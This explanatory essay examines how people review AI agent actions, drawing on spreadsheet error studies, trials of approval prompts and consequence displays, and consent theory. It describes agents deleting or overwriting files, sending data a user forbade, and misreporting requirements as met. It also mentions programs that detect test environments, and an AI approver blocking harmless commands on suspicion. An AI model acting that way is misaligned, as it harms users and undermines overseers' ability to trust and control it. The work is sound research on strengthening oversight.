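Researchers call this end-user programming. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, define it as writing a program mainly for one's own use, as a teacher does with a spreadsheet that adds up grades. They cite a projection that in 2012, under 3 million people in the United States would program for a living, while over 55 million would use a spreadsheet or database at work, many of them writing formulas or queries.

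Spreadsheet users' mistakes can be expensive. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of a formula error. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) describes sudden budget cuts at the University of Toledo after a formula overstated its expected revenue by $2.4 million. A wrong formula rarely causes a crash and, like a wrong database query, often just returns a plausible number.

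### How many errors people find

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors across nine inspection experiments, in which more than 1,000 participants searched spreadsheets for errors.

Earlier studies mostly relied on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made by accident while forecasting a company's income. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing only that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 (56%), close to the rate for planted errors.

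Five more students ran two error-checking programs on the same spreadsheets. They already knew where the errors were and only had to say whether a program had usefully flagged them. Out of 970 opportunities, they recorded five useful flags, all by the same student. The test was a little unfair to the software because it left out features that map a spreadsheet's structure. In a separate audit of 50 working spreadsheets, auditors found 43% of the errors using such maps.

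Software has also improved since 2010. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 language models on a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The weakest found four and the best found all 12. Longer jobs were still difficult in mid-2026, when the best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) scored 34.9% on business tasks that included finding and repairing errors.

The figures for human inspectors include the share of errors they caught but not the share of correct formulas they flagged, so the figures don't show how well inspectors can tell good formulas from bad ones.

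### Which errors people miss

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates of 85–99% for slips such as typing errors, 40–60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for faults in the overall model, such as leaving out a cost. The detection rates for accidental errors fit this pattern loosely. Inspectors found 11 of 16 errors (69%) in which the author had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 39 of 81 (48%) in which the plan itself was wrong. With only 16 errors of the first kind, the difference could be due to chance.

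An experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko summarise, fits it less well. Anderson asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, to look for 15 planted errors. On average, they found 37% of them.

| Planted error | People who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula uses the number 25 instead of cell C25 | 55% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
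| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| A number stored as text | 15% |

Here people noticed omissions more often than typing errors. An omission is probably easier to notice when it affects one formula and the rest of the sheet suggests what is missing. When the author has left a cost out of the whole model, nothing in the sheet shows that it is missing. The side effects of an agent's action are more like that missing cost. For example, the text of a proposed calendar deletion doesn't mention the emails that guests will receive, so the reviewer has to think of them unprompted.

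Studies conflict on whether experience helps people find spreadsheet errors. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced users found errors faster than others but didn't find more. Bishop and McDaid gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students corrected 58%. Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, also found that experience helped, as did knowing what types of error to look for.

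### Making errors and finding them

Panko argues that people are much better at avoiding errors in formulas than at finding them. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells, while inspectors in other experiments missed about 40% of errors.

Panko often says that accuracy falls from 95–98% when people write formulas to about 60% when they check them, but these percentages measure different things. The first is the share of all formulas that are right, and the second is the share of *wrong* formulas that reviewers find. An inspector who declared every formula correct would also be right 95–98% of the time, but would find no errors. Missed errors are still a practical problem, because even a small error rate per formula adds up across a spreadsheet.

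If each formula independently has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that at least one of N formulas is wrong is:

1 − (1 − e)^N

With an error rate of 2% and 100 formulas, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Inspection lowers the error rate, but the result is still uncomfortable:

| Stage | Errors per formula | Chance of at least one error in 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 2% | 87% |
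| After one inspector who finds 60% | 0.8% | 55% |
| After a team of three that finds 83% | 0.34% | 29% |

In an experiment by Panko, people working alone caught 63% of spreadsheet errors and teams of three caught 83%. If three people missed errors independently, they would catch about 95% between them (1 − 0.37³). They evidently tend to miss the same ones, so asking a second or third colleague to approve an action may help less than it seems.

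Real spreadsheets don't follow the formula exactly, since a person who misunderstands a tax rule may repeat the mistake in ten cells. But thorough inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them. Audits that were less thorough or counted only large errors found errors in a smaller share. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists audits of 367 spreadsheets that found errors in only 24%, but 273 of those spreadsheets came from one tax study, which counted only errors big enough to raise the tax due.

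The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If nobody reviews them, the chance that at least one harmful action runs is 63%. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions lowers it to 33%. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, lowers it to 58%.

### Confidence in unchecked work

People who build spreadsheets usually underestimate how likely they are to have made a mistake. For *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) asked 35 students who had each built a small income forecast to estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought their own spreadsheet was correct, well over half raised their hands.

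People also misjudge how errors accumulate. In a second experiment, students estimated the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5% on average, which was far too high. At that rate, a model with 42 cells would have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one error. Yet before they started, the students estimated the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at only about 49%. A user who thinks each approval carries a small risk may similarly underestimate the total risk over a long session.

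Telling students how many people had failed the same two tasks before seemed to help a little, but the groups were too small to be sure. In Panko's experiment, about seven of the 28 students who were warned (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with about two of the 27 who were not (7%).

Panko's explanation for the overconfidence also applies to reviewers, though they may be less attached to an agent's command than people are to formulas they wrote themselves. Skipping a check saves time and usually does no visible harm, and experts tend to know their own error rates only in fields where they get regular, detailed feedback. Someone who approves a command that quietly copies a password file gets no feedback.

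### Coloured cells and pop-ups

Researchers in end-user software engineering have tried to help spreadsheet users find errors without turning them into programmers. In one approach, users tick a cell whose value looks right, and its border shifts from red towards blue to show how well they have tested it. In experiments, such colouring improved users' testing and reduced their overconfidence, even without training.

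Another approach makes the flow of data visible. The user states what range of values a cell may have, and the software works out the ranges of the cells that depend on it. Suppose a worker's weekly hours must be between 0 and 40 and the pay is $25 an hour. The software calculates a weekly pay range of $0 to $1,000. If the user has said that weekly pay never exceeds $800, the two ranges conflict, and the software circles them in red. Either the formula or one of the user's beliefs is wrong.

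*Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging* (Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of drawing attention to these ranges. Thirty-eight business students were asked to debug two spreadsheets. Sixteen saw only the red circles and similar marks, and could point at them for an explanation. The other 22 saw the same marks but also got the explanations in pop-up boxes, which appeared an average of 46 times per person and had to be dealt with before continuing.

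The students who got the pop-ups understood the ranges less well, answering 46% of questions about them correctly, against 67% for the students who could choose when to read an explanation. The two groups understood the basics about equally well, but the pop-up group did worse on how a range passes from one cell to another. Both groups entered ranges equally accurately, with 95% correct. The 16 students came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't assigned them to the groups at random.

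An approval prompt also requires an answer before work continues, so people may learn little from it too. The remedy is harder to apply to agents, because users can look at a red circle when they have time, but they need to consider a folder deletion before the agent carries it out.

Excel can draw arrows to the cells that a formula uses, but when a cell is on another sheet, the arrow leads only to an icon. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook took a figure from the wrong cell of another sheet and also multiplied it by four when it shouldn't have. Five of the 13 professionals repaired it fully. Another six noticed a problem but corrected it wrongly, mostly by fixing the cell reference and leaving the multiplication. A reviewer could likewise spot one mistake in a command, ask the agent to fix it, and then approve a version that still contains another.

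### An agent that works in steps

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work in Excel. They first watched eight people use a simple agent that carried out a task one step at a time and highlighted every cell it changed. The participants liked the steps but found it impractical to click through a large range of cells to see how the agent had calculated them. Five were reluctant to change a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later steps.

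The researchers then built Pista, which pauses when it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula, the cells it reads and fills, and a plain-language explanation. The user can ask questions or edit the step. If an edit affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

Sixteen people each did one financial task with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

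| Average result | Pista | All changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the difference in explanations is clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.015). The explanation score counts how often people mentioned things like a step, a formula or a reason, so a higher score means a fuller explanation but not necessarily a more accurate one. The count of problems includes some that the software pointed out. The researchers didn't report how many problems there were to find, so the count doesn't give a catch rate.

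People felt more in control with Pista and trusted it more, although they completed about as much of the task without it. Sabouri and colleagues present the added trust as a strength because it came from inspecting the work, but if results don't improve, more trust may just lead people to check less. One participant said that because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

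The participants were graduate students and finance professionals who already used Excel, and most used language models often. The study therefore gives some reason to think that steps help people follow an agent in a program they know, but it doesn't show that steps would help in an unfamiliar one.

### Is 60% too optimistic for approval prompts?

Non-technical reviewers would probably do worse than spreadsheet inspectors, because finding errors is an inspector's whole task, while an approval prompt interrupts some other task. Inspectors can also see what each formula produces and change a number to see what happens, whereas a reviewer has to decide before the action runs.

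Inspectors also have more time. Panko recommends that programmers inspect about 100 lines of code an hour, or 36 seconds a line, and stop after about an hour because their attention fades. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment had no time limit and spent an average of 28 minutes on three small sheets. Many people spend a few seconds on an approval prompt and look for anything odd. Panko says the equivalent habit with spreadsheets, checking whether the results seem reasonable, is popular but doesn't work.

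The participants weren't trained as programmers, but they had learned to read formulas by taking courses in Excel or using it at work. A salesperson looking at a shell command is more like somebody who has never seen a formula. A spreadsheet also usually contains the cells that its formulas depend on, while a command like `npm run analyze` depends on files that the prompt doesn't show.

On the other hand, a proposed action is much smaller than a spreadsheet. Inspectors miss some errors because they never look at the cells that contain them. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells people selected and found that the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. A reviewer with one short command on the screen can at least look at all of it.

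But reviewers can check a formula and still miss the error in it. One formula in the workbook warned when spending exceeded 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked that cell twice, but only 38% fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. With only 13 professionals, that gap may be chance. The professionals who fixed the formula spent 14 seconds on their first visit to the cell. Bishop and McDaid suspect that those who missed the error understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine it closely.

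People did better at applying a stated rule to visible facts. The instructions said, for example, that only employees with certain codes could receive overtime pay, and the payroll sheet included payments that broke such rules. Students corrected 65% of these violations and professionals 85%, the highest rate for any type of error in the workbook. Someone who doesn't understand formulas can still compare an employee's code and payment with the rule. A non-technical reviewer might do similarly well if an approval prompt showed the equivalent facts, such as who will receive a file and whether it contains customers' names.

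## Does showing consequences instead of commands help?

A consequence display is an approval prompt that shows an action's effect, as computed or observed by the system, alongside the action's text. Hossain and colleagues published the most direct test so far in November 2026. They gave 80 people one of four approval prompts and recorded 960 decisions. People with the consequence display approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with an ordinary prompt, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests.

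### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The test included requests like the one in the bookkeeping example, where an agent proposes to email an auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user had said to send only totals. The user had allowed the agent to read the invoices, write files and email this auditor, so the violation shows up only when the steps are checked together.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The four prompts gave reviewers different chances of noticing a cumulative violation.

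| Prompt | What a reviewer would see in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the proposed email |
| Exact action | The exact file and recipient as well |
| Full log | The user's original rule and every earlier step as well, in order of time |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the full log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated above the buttons |

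In the consequence display, the statement above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer has to compare this with the user's rule, which appears word for word at the top, because the statement doesn't call the transfer a violation. Since the full log contains the same facts, any difference between the last two prompts comes from how the facts are arranged.

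### What happened to approvals

Twenty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, used each prompt. After two practice rounds, each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Some requests came after as many as 12 steps.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | d′ | c |
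|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are new calculations from the study's pooled counts. With the plain prompt, for example, reviewers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 harmless ones. The z values for these rates are −0.126 and −1.383, and their difference, d′, is 1.26.

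Reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones as the prompts showed more, but they also became readier to refuse, as the falling c shows. If people with the plain prompt had stayed at a d′ of 1.26 but become as ready to refuse as those with the consequence display, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and refused about 21% of harmless ones. Greater caution could therefore explain a good part of the fall in approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%. People who used the consequence display did better than these estimates on both counts, refusing only 14.2% of harmless requests.

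The rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 is also less certain than the table suggests. Even if all the decisions were independent, a rough 95% interval for the rise would run from just below zero to about 1.1. The rise in comprehension is clearer, at almost 25 percentage points. But Hossain and colleagues don't list the comprehension questions, and a question about where a file came from is much easier when the answer is on the screen.

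People understood more with the consequence display, but it took more effort. They scored 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for people who saw the plain prompt. At the median time per decision, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes with the display and 14 without it. Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and nobody has tested whether people would still read a consequence display after that many.

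### Is it the facts or the arrangement?

Most of the improvement came as the prompts added facts, before the consequence display was used. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the plain prompt to 39 with the full log, then to 29 when the consequence display rearranged the same facts.

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the difference may be due to chance.

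The interval is wide because only 20 users saw each prompt. A person who is cautious about one request tends to be cautious about the next, so 120 decisions by 20 people provide less information than 120 decisions by 120 people. The results for the two prompts differed by ten requests, and each person saw six unsafe ones. Two people who approved everything could produce most of that difference if both got the log. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

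The estimated gain in comprehension over the log, 5.1 points, is similarly uncertain (−4.1 to 14.8). The evidence for time saved is slightly stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. This saving is plausible because a short statement should take less time to read, and there is no sign that people made worse decisions as a result.

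The consequence display seemed to help most when the log was long. After 12-step tasks, reviewers approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the display and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. If an agent copies private rows into one file, builds a second file from the first and attaches the second to an email, a single sentence about the attachment may omit that it came from private rows. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation in such cases, but they haven't tested either.

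### Explaining the command

A simpler remedy is to keep the command and add an explanation, as the Cursor user quoted earlier requested. Claude Code now offers this on some approval prompts, where pressing Ctrl+E shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook still tells users to ask five questions before approving anything they didn't write, including exactly which files the command touches and whether it can be undone.

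There is little evidence that explanations improve people's decisions. In a 2024 user study reported in *RACONTEUR*, 52 computer science students rated explanations of 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands. A model trained for the task and three general models, including GPT-4, generated the explanations. The specialised model got the best ratings on malicious commands, while GPT-4 scored slightly higher for explaining the details of harmless ones. The students liked detailed, well-organised explanations with explicit warnings.

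Ratings don't show whether the students would have caught more malicious commands, but the researchers also had a stand-in, GPT-3.5-Turbo, another model of that period, use the explanations to sort the commands into malicious and harmless. It recognised 79.2% of the malicious commands from the specialised model's explanations and 59.8% from GPT-4's. The better explanations evidently contained more of the information needed to judge a command, at least for a language model. Today's models would write much better explanations.

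Even with a perfect explanation of `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*`, a reviewer can't know which folder the command will empty until someone checks what `$WORKDIR` is set to on the machine.

### Running the command first

*Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that finds out what a command does by running it before anyone approves it. Caper saves the state of a sealed-off environment containing the agent's project, then runs the command there without network access and records what happens. It reduces the recording, typically about 60 kilobytes, to a report of about one kilobyte that lists changed files, attempts to connect to other computers, text printed on the screen and any passwords or keys the command read. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the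 refusal.

This experiment shows how much a reviewer can learn from effects that the text leaves out, although it involves no human reviewers. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary request, such as deploying a website, involves a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless version that differs only in what the tool does.

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 3.9% of both the harmful commands and their harmless twins. Caper's approver blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins. Without the effects report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins, so it was then protecting files largely by blocking commands on suspicion.

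The experiment also tested something close to a command explainer. A model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. With these predictions, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when the approver saw observed effects. But the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. Predictions can make a reviewer careful, but they may not give the reviewer a reason to approve, as observed effects can.

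Because the researchers designed these tasks to make the text useless, the figures exaggerate the advantage in everyday work. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode, the best existing system in the comparison, and 19.7% with no approval at all.

Another option is to let the agent keep working but hold back its changes until the user has seen them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that does this. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The paper illustrates the advantage with a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt contained a dense shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards, although its effect was just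 to change "hello" to "replaced".

In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. These tests with agents don't show whether a person would have spotted the damage in the list of changes.

Neither system can preview everything. Restoring a saved folder doesn't retrieve a password that a command has already sent to someone, so Caper cuts off the network and YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads sensitive files. API requests are even harder to preview, because the agent can't delete a calendar entry on Google's servers as a test and then take back the emails sent to the guests. Unless the service offers a trial run, the system has to compute the consequences of such actions from the service's rules and settings.

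### A better display and the same missed errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, provide the best reason for caution. In three studies with 12 participants each, they examined how people check a trace, the record of an agent's steps. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The participants usually judged whether an answer the agent had found on the web was right, so they were reviewing finished work rather than approving an action.

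The first study used the existing display, which listed every step with screenshots and summaries. People found it long-winded and missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six sessions, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

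The second study compared three summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The flowchart's focus on process may also have contributed, since several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

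For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

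The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display. The time saving could easily be due to chance in a study this small. The extra confidence of people who missed an error is slightly better supported, though its interval only just excludes zero.

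This result may not count against consequence displays in general, because the two kinds of display get their facts from different sources. Hossain and colleagues' display used a record of what the agent had actually done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their checklist by hand to match the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. One participant said the system "just seems like it's 100% confident" when it displays a tick.

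Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays. People with less time would depend more on the ticks.

### What a display has to show

The facts on a display should come from something other than the agent that proposed the action, because an agent that is mistaken about a folder will describe it incorrectly. The facts should also be specific. *Shall We Approve?* tested Caper's reports without the before-and-after text, so that an overwritten file appeared only as a file that had changed size. Harm in the 51 overwriting tasks rose from 3 cases to 10. Deletions were as easy to catch as before, since a missing file needs no further detail.

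Specific facts still need translating for a non-technical reviewer. In one test, a command for updating a database also removed three of its tables. Caper's report showed that `app.db` had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the AI model to infer possible data loss. An office worker would probably need to see that the customer table was gone. YoloFS has the same problem when users must decide whether a command may read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, since the choice only makes sense to someone who knows that this file normally holds a private key.

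Results from a less capable AI approver suggest what can happen when the reviewer can't interpret the facts. When shown observed effects, it wrongly blocked 4.9% of the harmless twins, down from 53.9%, but harm occurred in 34 of the 102 dangerous tasks, up from 26. The rise in harm could be chance, but a detailed report may also reassure a weak reviewer, which then approves more actions, including some it should refuse.

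Reviewers also need to see the user's own instructions alongside the action's effect. Hossain and colleagues' violation-tracking software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without access to the user's rules, it detected only 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. Emailing invoice rows to an auditor, for example, is wrong only because this user prohibited it.

Naming only the kind of consequence helps much less. Yan had one group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and ran anyway. The group's rate of blocking such overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action individually. The two systems differed in several ways,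 and some participants presumably wanted the extra actions. But someone who has just read a warning about deletions in general may not notice that nobody asked for a particular deletion.

### When the system misses a consequence

The consequence displays in the four-prompt experiment were always right. The software behind a real display can miss a consequence, and the reviewer then never sees it.

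In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues ran their own software on 120 unsafe actions. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When the researchers withheld part of the record of the agent's steps, the software detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations. Real agents often use services that don't report everything they do, so incomplete records may be normal.

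Reviewers refused 72.5% of cumulative violations when the display described them correctly. If the software finds 63.8% of such violations and reviewers approve all the rest, they would refuse roughly 46% overall. Reviewers might catch some of the violations the software misses, as people did with the plain prompt. But they might also look less carefully than plain-prompt users, because the display appears to have already done the checking.

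Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises research from aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The calendar example shows how it could happen here. A person who reads "1 calendar entry will be removed" has less reason to wonder whether the guests will be told than someone who reads only `DELETE` and an event number, but the guests may still get an email.

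Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every stated consequence to the events behind it, so that reviewers can check it. That is sensible but probably not enough, since the Microsoft display also had such links and people still missed almost half of the wrong answers. A link helps someone who already doubts a statement, but it can't lead to a consequence that the display left out. The obvious next experiment, which Hossain and colleagues call for, is to deliberately show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure how many they catch. No one appears to have published such an experiment for approval prompts.

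Gaps that the software can detect are easier to handle, because it can display them. When records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain action let agents finish only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated. Caper's reports similarly record how much the system observed, and its AI approver is instructed not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety. A single trial run can miss effects, because a program may behave differently on another day or detect the test environment and wait. For the calendar entry, a display could add "Emails to guests: not checked", so the reviewer would at least know what to ask about.

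## Is approval without understanding consent?

The reviewers Hossain and colleagues tested didn't understand every action, even with a consequence display, so people will keep approving things they don't understand. If such an approval is consent, the user has allowed whatever the action does; otherwise, the company that makes the agent can't justify the result by saying that the user approved it.

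Suppose an office worker asks an agent to clear a project's temporary files. The approval prompt shows `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` with the description "Clear temporary files". She doesn't understand the command, but she clicks Yes. The variable holds the wrong path, and the command deletes a folder of signed contracts.

### The standard account

Philosophers have developed the theory of informed consent mainly for medicine. In the standard account, from Faden and Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), a patient gives informed consent by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. They require substantial rather than full understanding so that ordinary patients can meet the standard. They reserve the term for medicine and research, but accept that it could stretch to cover everyday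 authorisations such as "hiring an agent", meaning a human agent.

A user can click Yes on purpose without authorising the action. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising something from merely going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not permitted it, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way. A user who clicks Yes because the agent seems to know best, or to dismiss the dialog box, may not be authorising anything either.

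The worker clearly falls short on understanding. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* distinguishes understanding *that* one is authorising from understanding *what* one is authorising. She probably knows that she is giving permission, but she doesn't know which folder the command will empty.

It is less clear whether anyone controlled her decision. Nobody threatened her, but people can also control a decision by withholding information. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) compares two doctors offering an experimental injection. One knows of a risk and conceals it, which gives her illegitimate control over the patient's choice. The other doesn't know of the risk, so she can't be hiding it to influence him. By this test, an agent that is honestly wrong about a folder doesn't control the worker, but a company controls its users' decisions if it knows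 its calendar tool emails guests and leaves this off the prompt because users might refuse.

Finally, authorising something means taking on some responsibility for it as well as letting somebody else do it, and Faden and Beauchamp think a person has to understand both. Anthropic tells Cowork's users that they remain responsible for what it does, but someone who hasn't read this might assume that the company vouches for the command.

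### The case for calling it void

On the standard account, then, the worker didn't give informed consent to losing the contracts. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention is usually impermissible without sufficiently informed consent, even if it would help the patient.

*Contentment is not consent*, an article on the rights of disabled people, describes a case invented by the philosopher Tom Dougherty that resembles the worker's. A patient and a medic have no language in common. However friendly they are, the patient can't give valid consent, so the medic has to justify any treatment as being in the patient's interests. Similarly, an office worker can't read a shell command. Unlike the patient, she gets a description in her own language, but it comes from the agent that is asking for her permission.

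Onora O'Neill argues more generally in *Some limits of informed consent* that people consent to an action under some description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to what the description implies or what the action causes. After a scandal at Alder Hey, a British hospital that had kept organs from dead children, some parents said they had agreed to the removal of tissue but not of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. The worker has an even stronger case for not having consented, since "clear temporary files" doesn't imply deleting contracts.

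This argument may set too high a standard for consent. Nobody foresees every consequence of an action, so by that standard even an expert who approves `npm run analyze` hasn't consented to all of its effects. Dougherty raises a similar worry about medicine in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. Patients and research participants regularly misunderstand basic facts that doctors have told them, and if this voided their consent, malpractice would be widespread.

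A user's refusal counts even if she doesn't understand the proposed action and her approval would therefore be void. *Contentment is not consent* explains that refusing doesn't hand over any power, so an objection has force even from someone who couldn't give valid consent. If the worker had refused because the command looked frightening, the agent should have stopped, whether or not her fear made sense.

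### How much does a person have to understand?

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always better. Lerner (2008) explains in a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill*, that they see consent as waiving a particular obligation, such as the obligation not to cut people open. The standard for consent should therefore depend on what the person waives, and be higher for open-heart surgery than for taking a pulse. On this view, a very low standard of consent is enough for an agent to list file names, but emptying a folder requires a much higher one.

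O'Neill advises giving people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw their consent. Someone who chooses not to ask for more has judged for herself that she knows enough. An approval prompt could follow this advice with a short statement, a button for details and an undo option. But that wouldn't have been enough for the worker. The details help only if the system has looked up the value of `WORKDIR`, and she can't withdraw her consent to a finished deletion unless a copy exists. O'Neill concedes that she likewise can't withdraw her consent to having her appendix removed once the surgery is done.

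Millum and Bromwich require much less understanding. A person has to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to allow. The last requires the two parties to share an understanding of what will become permissible, though they needn't picture the same thing.

One test case is a patient who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used in blood tests, but the doctor uses a much wider one that he would have refused. If he took her to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even if it surprises him. If he took her to mean the thin kind and she meant the wide kind, they failed to communicate and he hasn't consented to any needle.

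"Temporary files" had its ordinary meaning both in the prompt and for the worker, and signed contracts aren't temporary files. So even under this undemanding theory, the company didn't have her consent to the deletion that happened. The theory does allow the many harmless approvals in which a user can't read the command but the description is accurate to count as consent.

*From the Director*, a column from the research ethics association PRIM&R, describes the "fair transaction" model of the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in which consent can be valid without comprehension. The columnist admires their paper but isn't sure she agrees.

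Millum and Bromwich discuss an example from the same two philosophers. A neighbour asks to borrow a lawn blower, and the owner mishears "lawn mower" and says yes. The neighbour does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But Millum and Bromwich add that if he had asked to keep it, the owner could demand it back, because her consent was invalid. Whether someone acted wrongly is therefore a separate question from whether the consent was valid, though arguments about agents tend to confuse the two. A company may have acted reasonably in relying on a click and still owe the user help in putting things right.

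| Theory | What the person must understand | What this implies for an accurately described command she can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | The action's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives | Usually not valid, since few prompts cover all of these |
| Manson and O'Neill | What the other party has to disclose, through communication that succeeds | Valid if the prompt got across what matters for this action |
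| Millum and Bromwich | That she is consenting, how to say yes or no, and what she is allowing | Often valid |
| Fair transaction | Nothing in particular | Can be valid |

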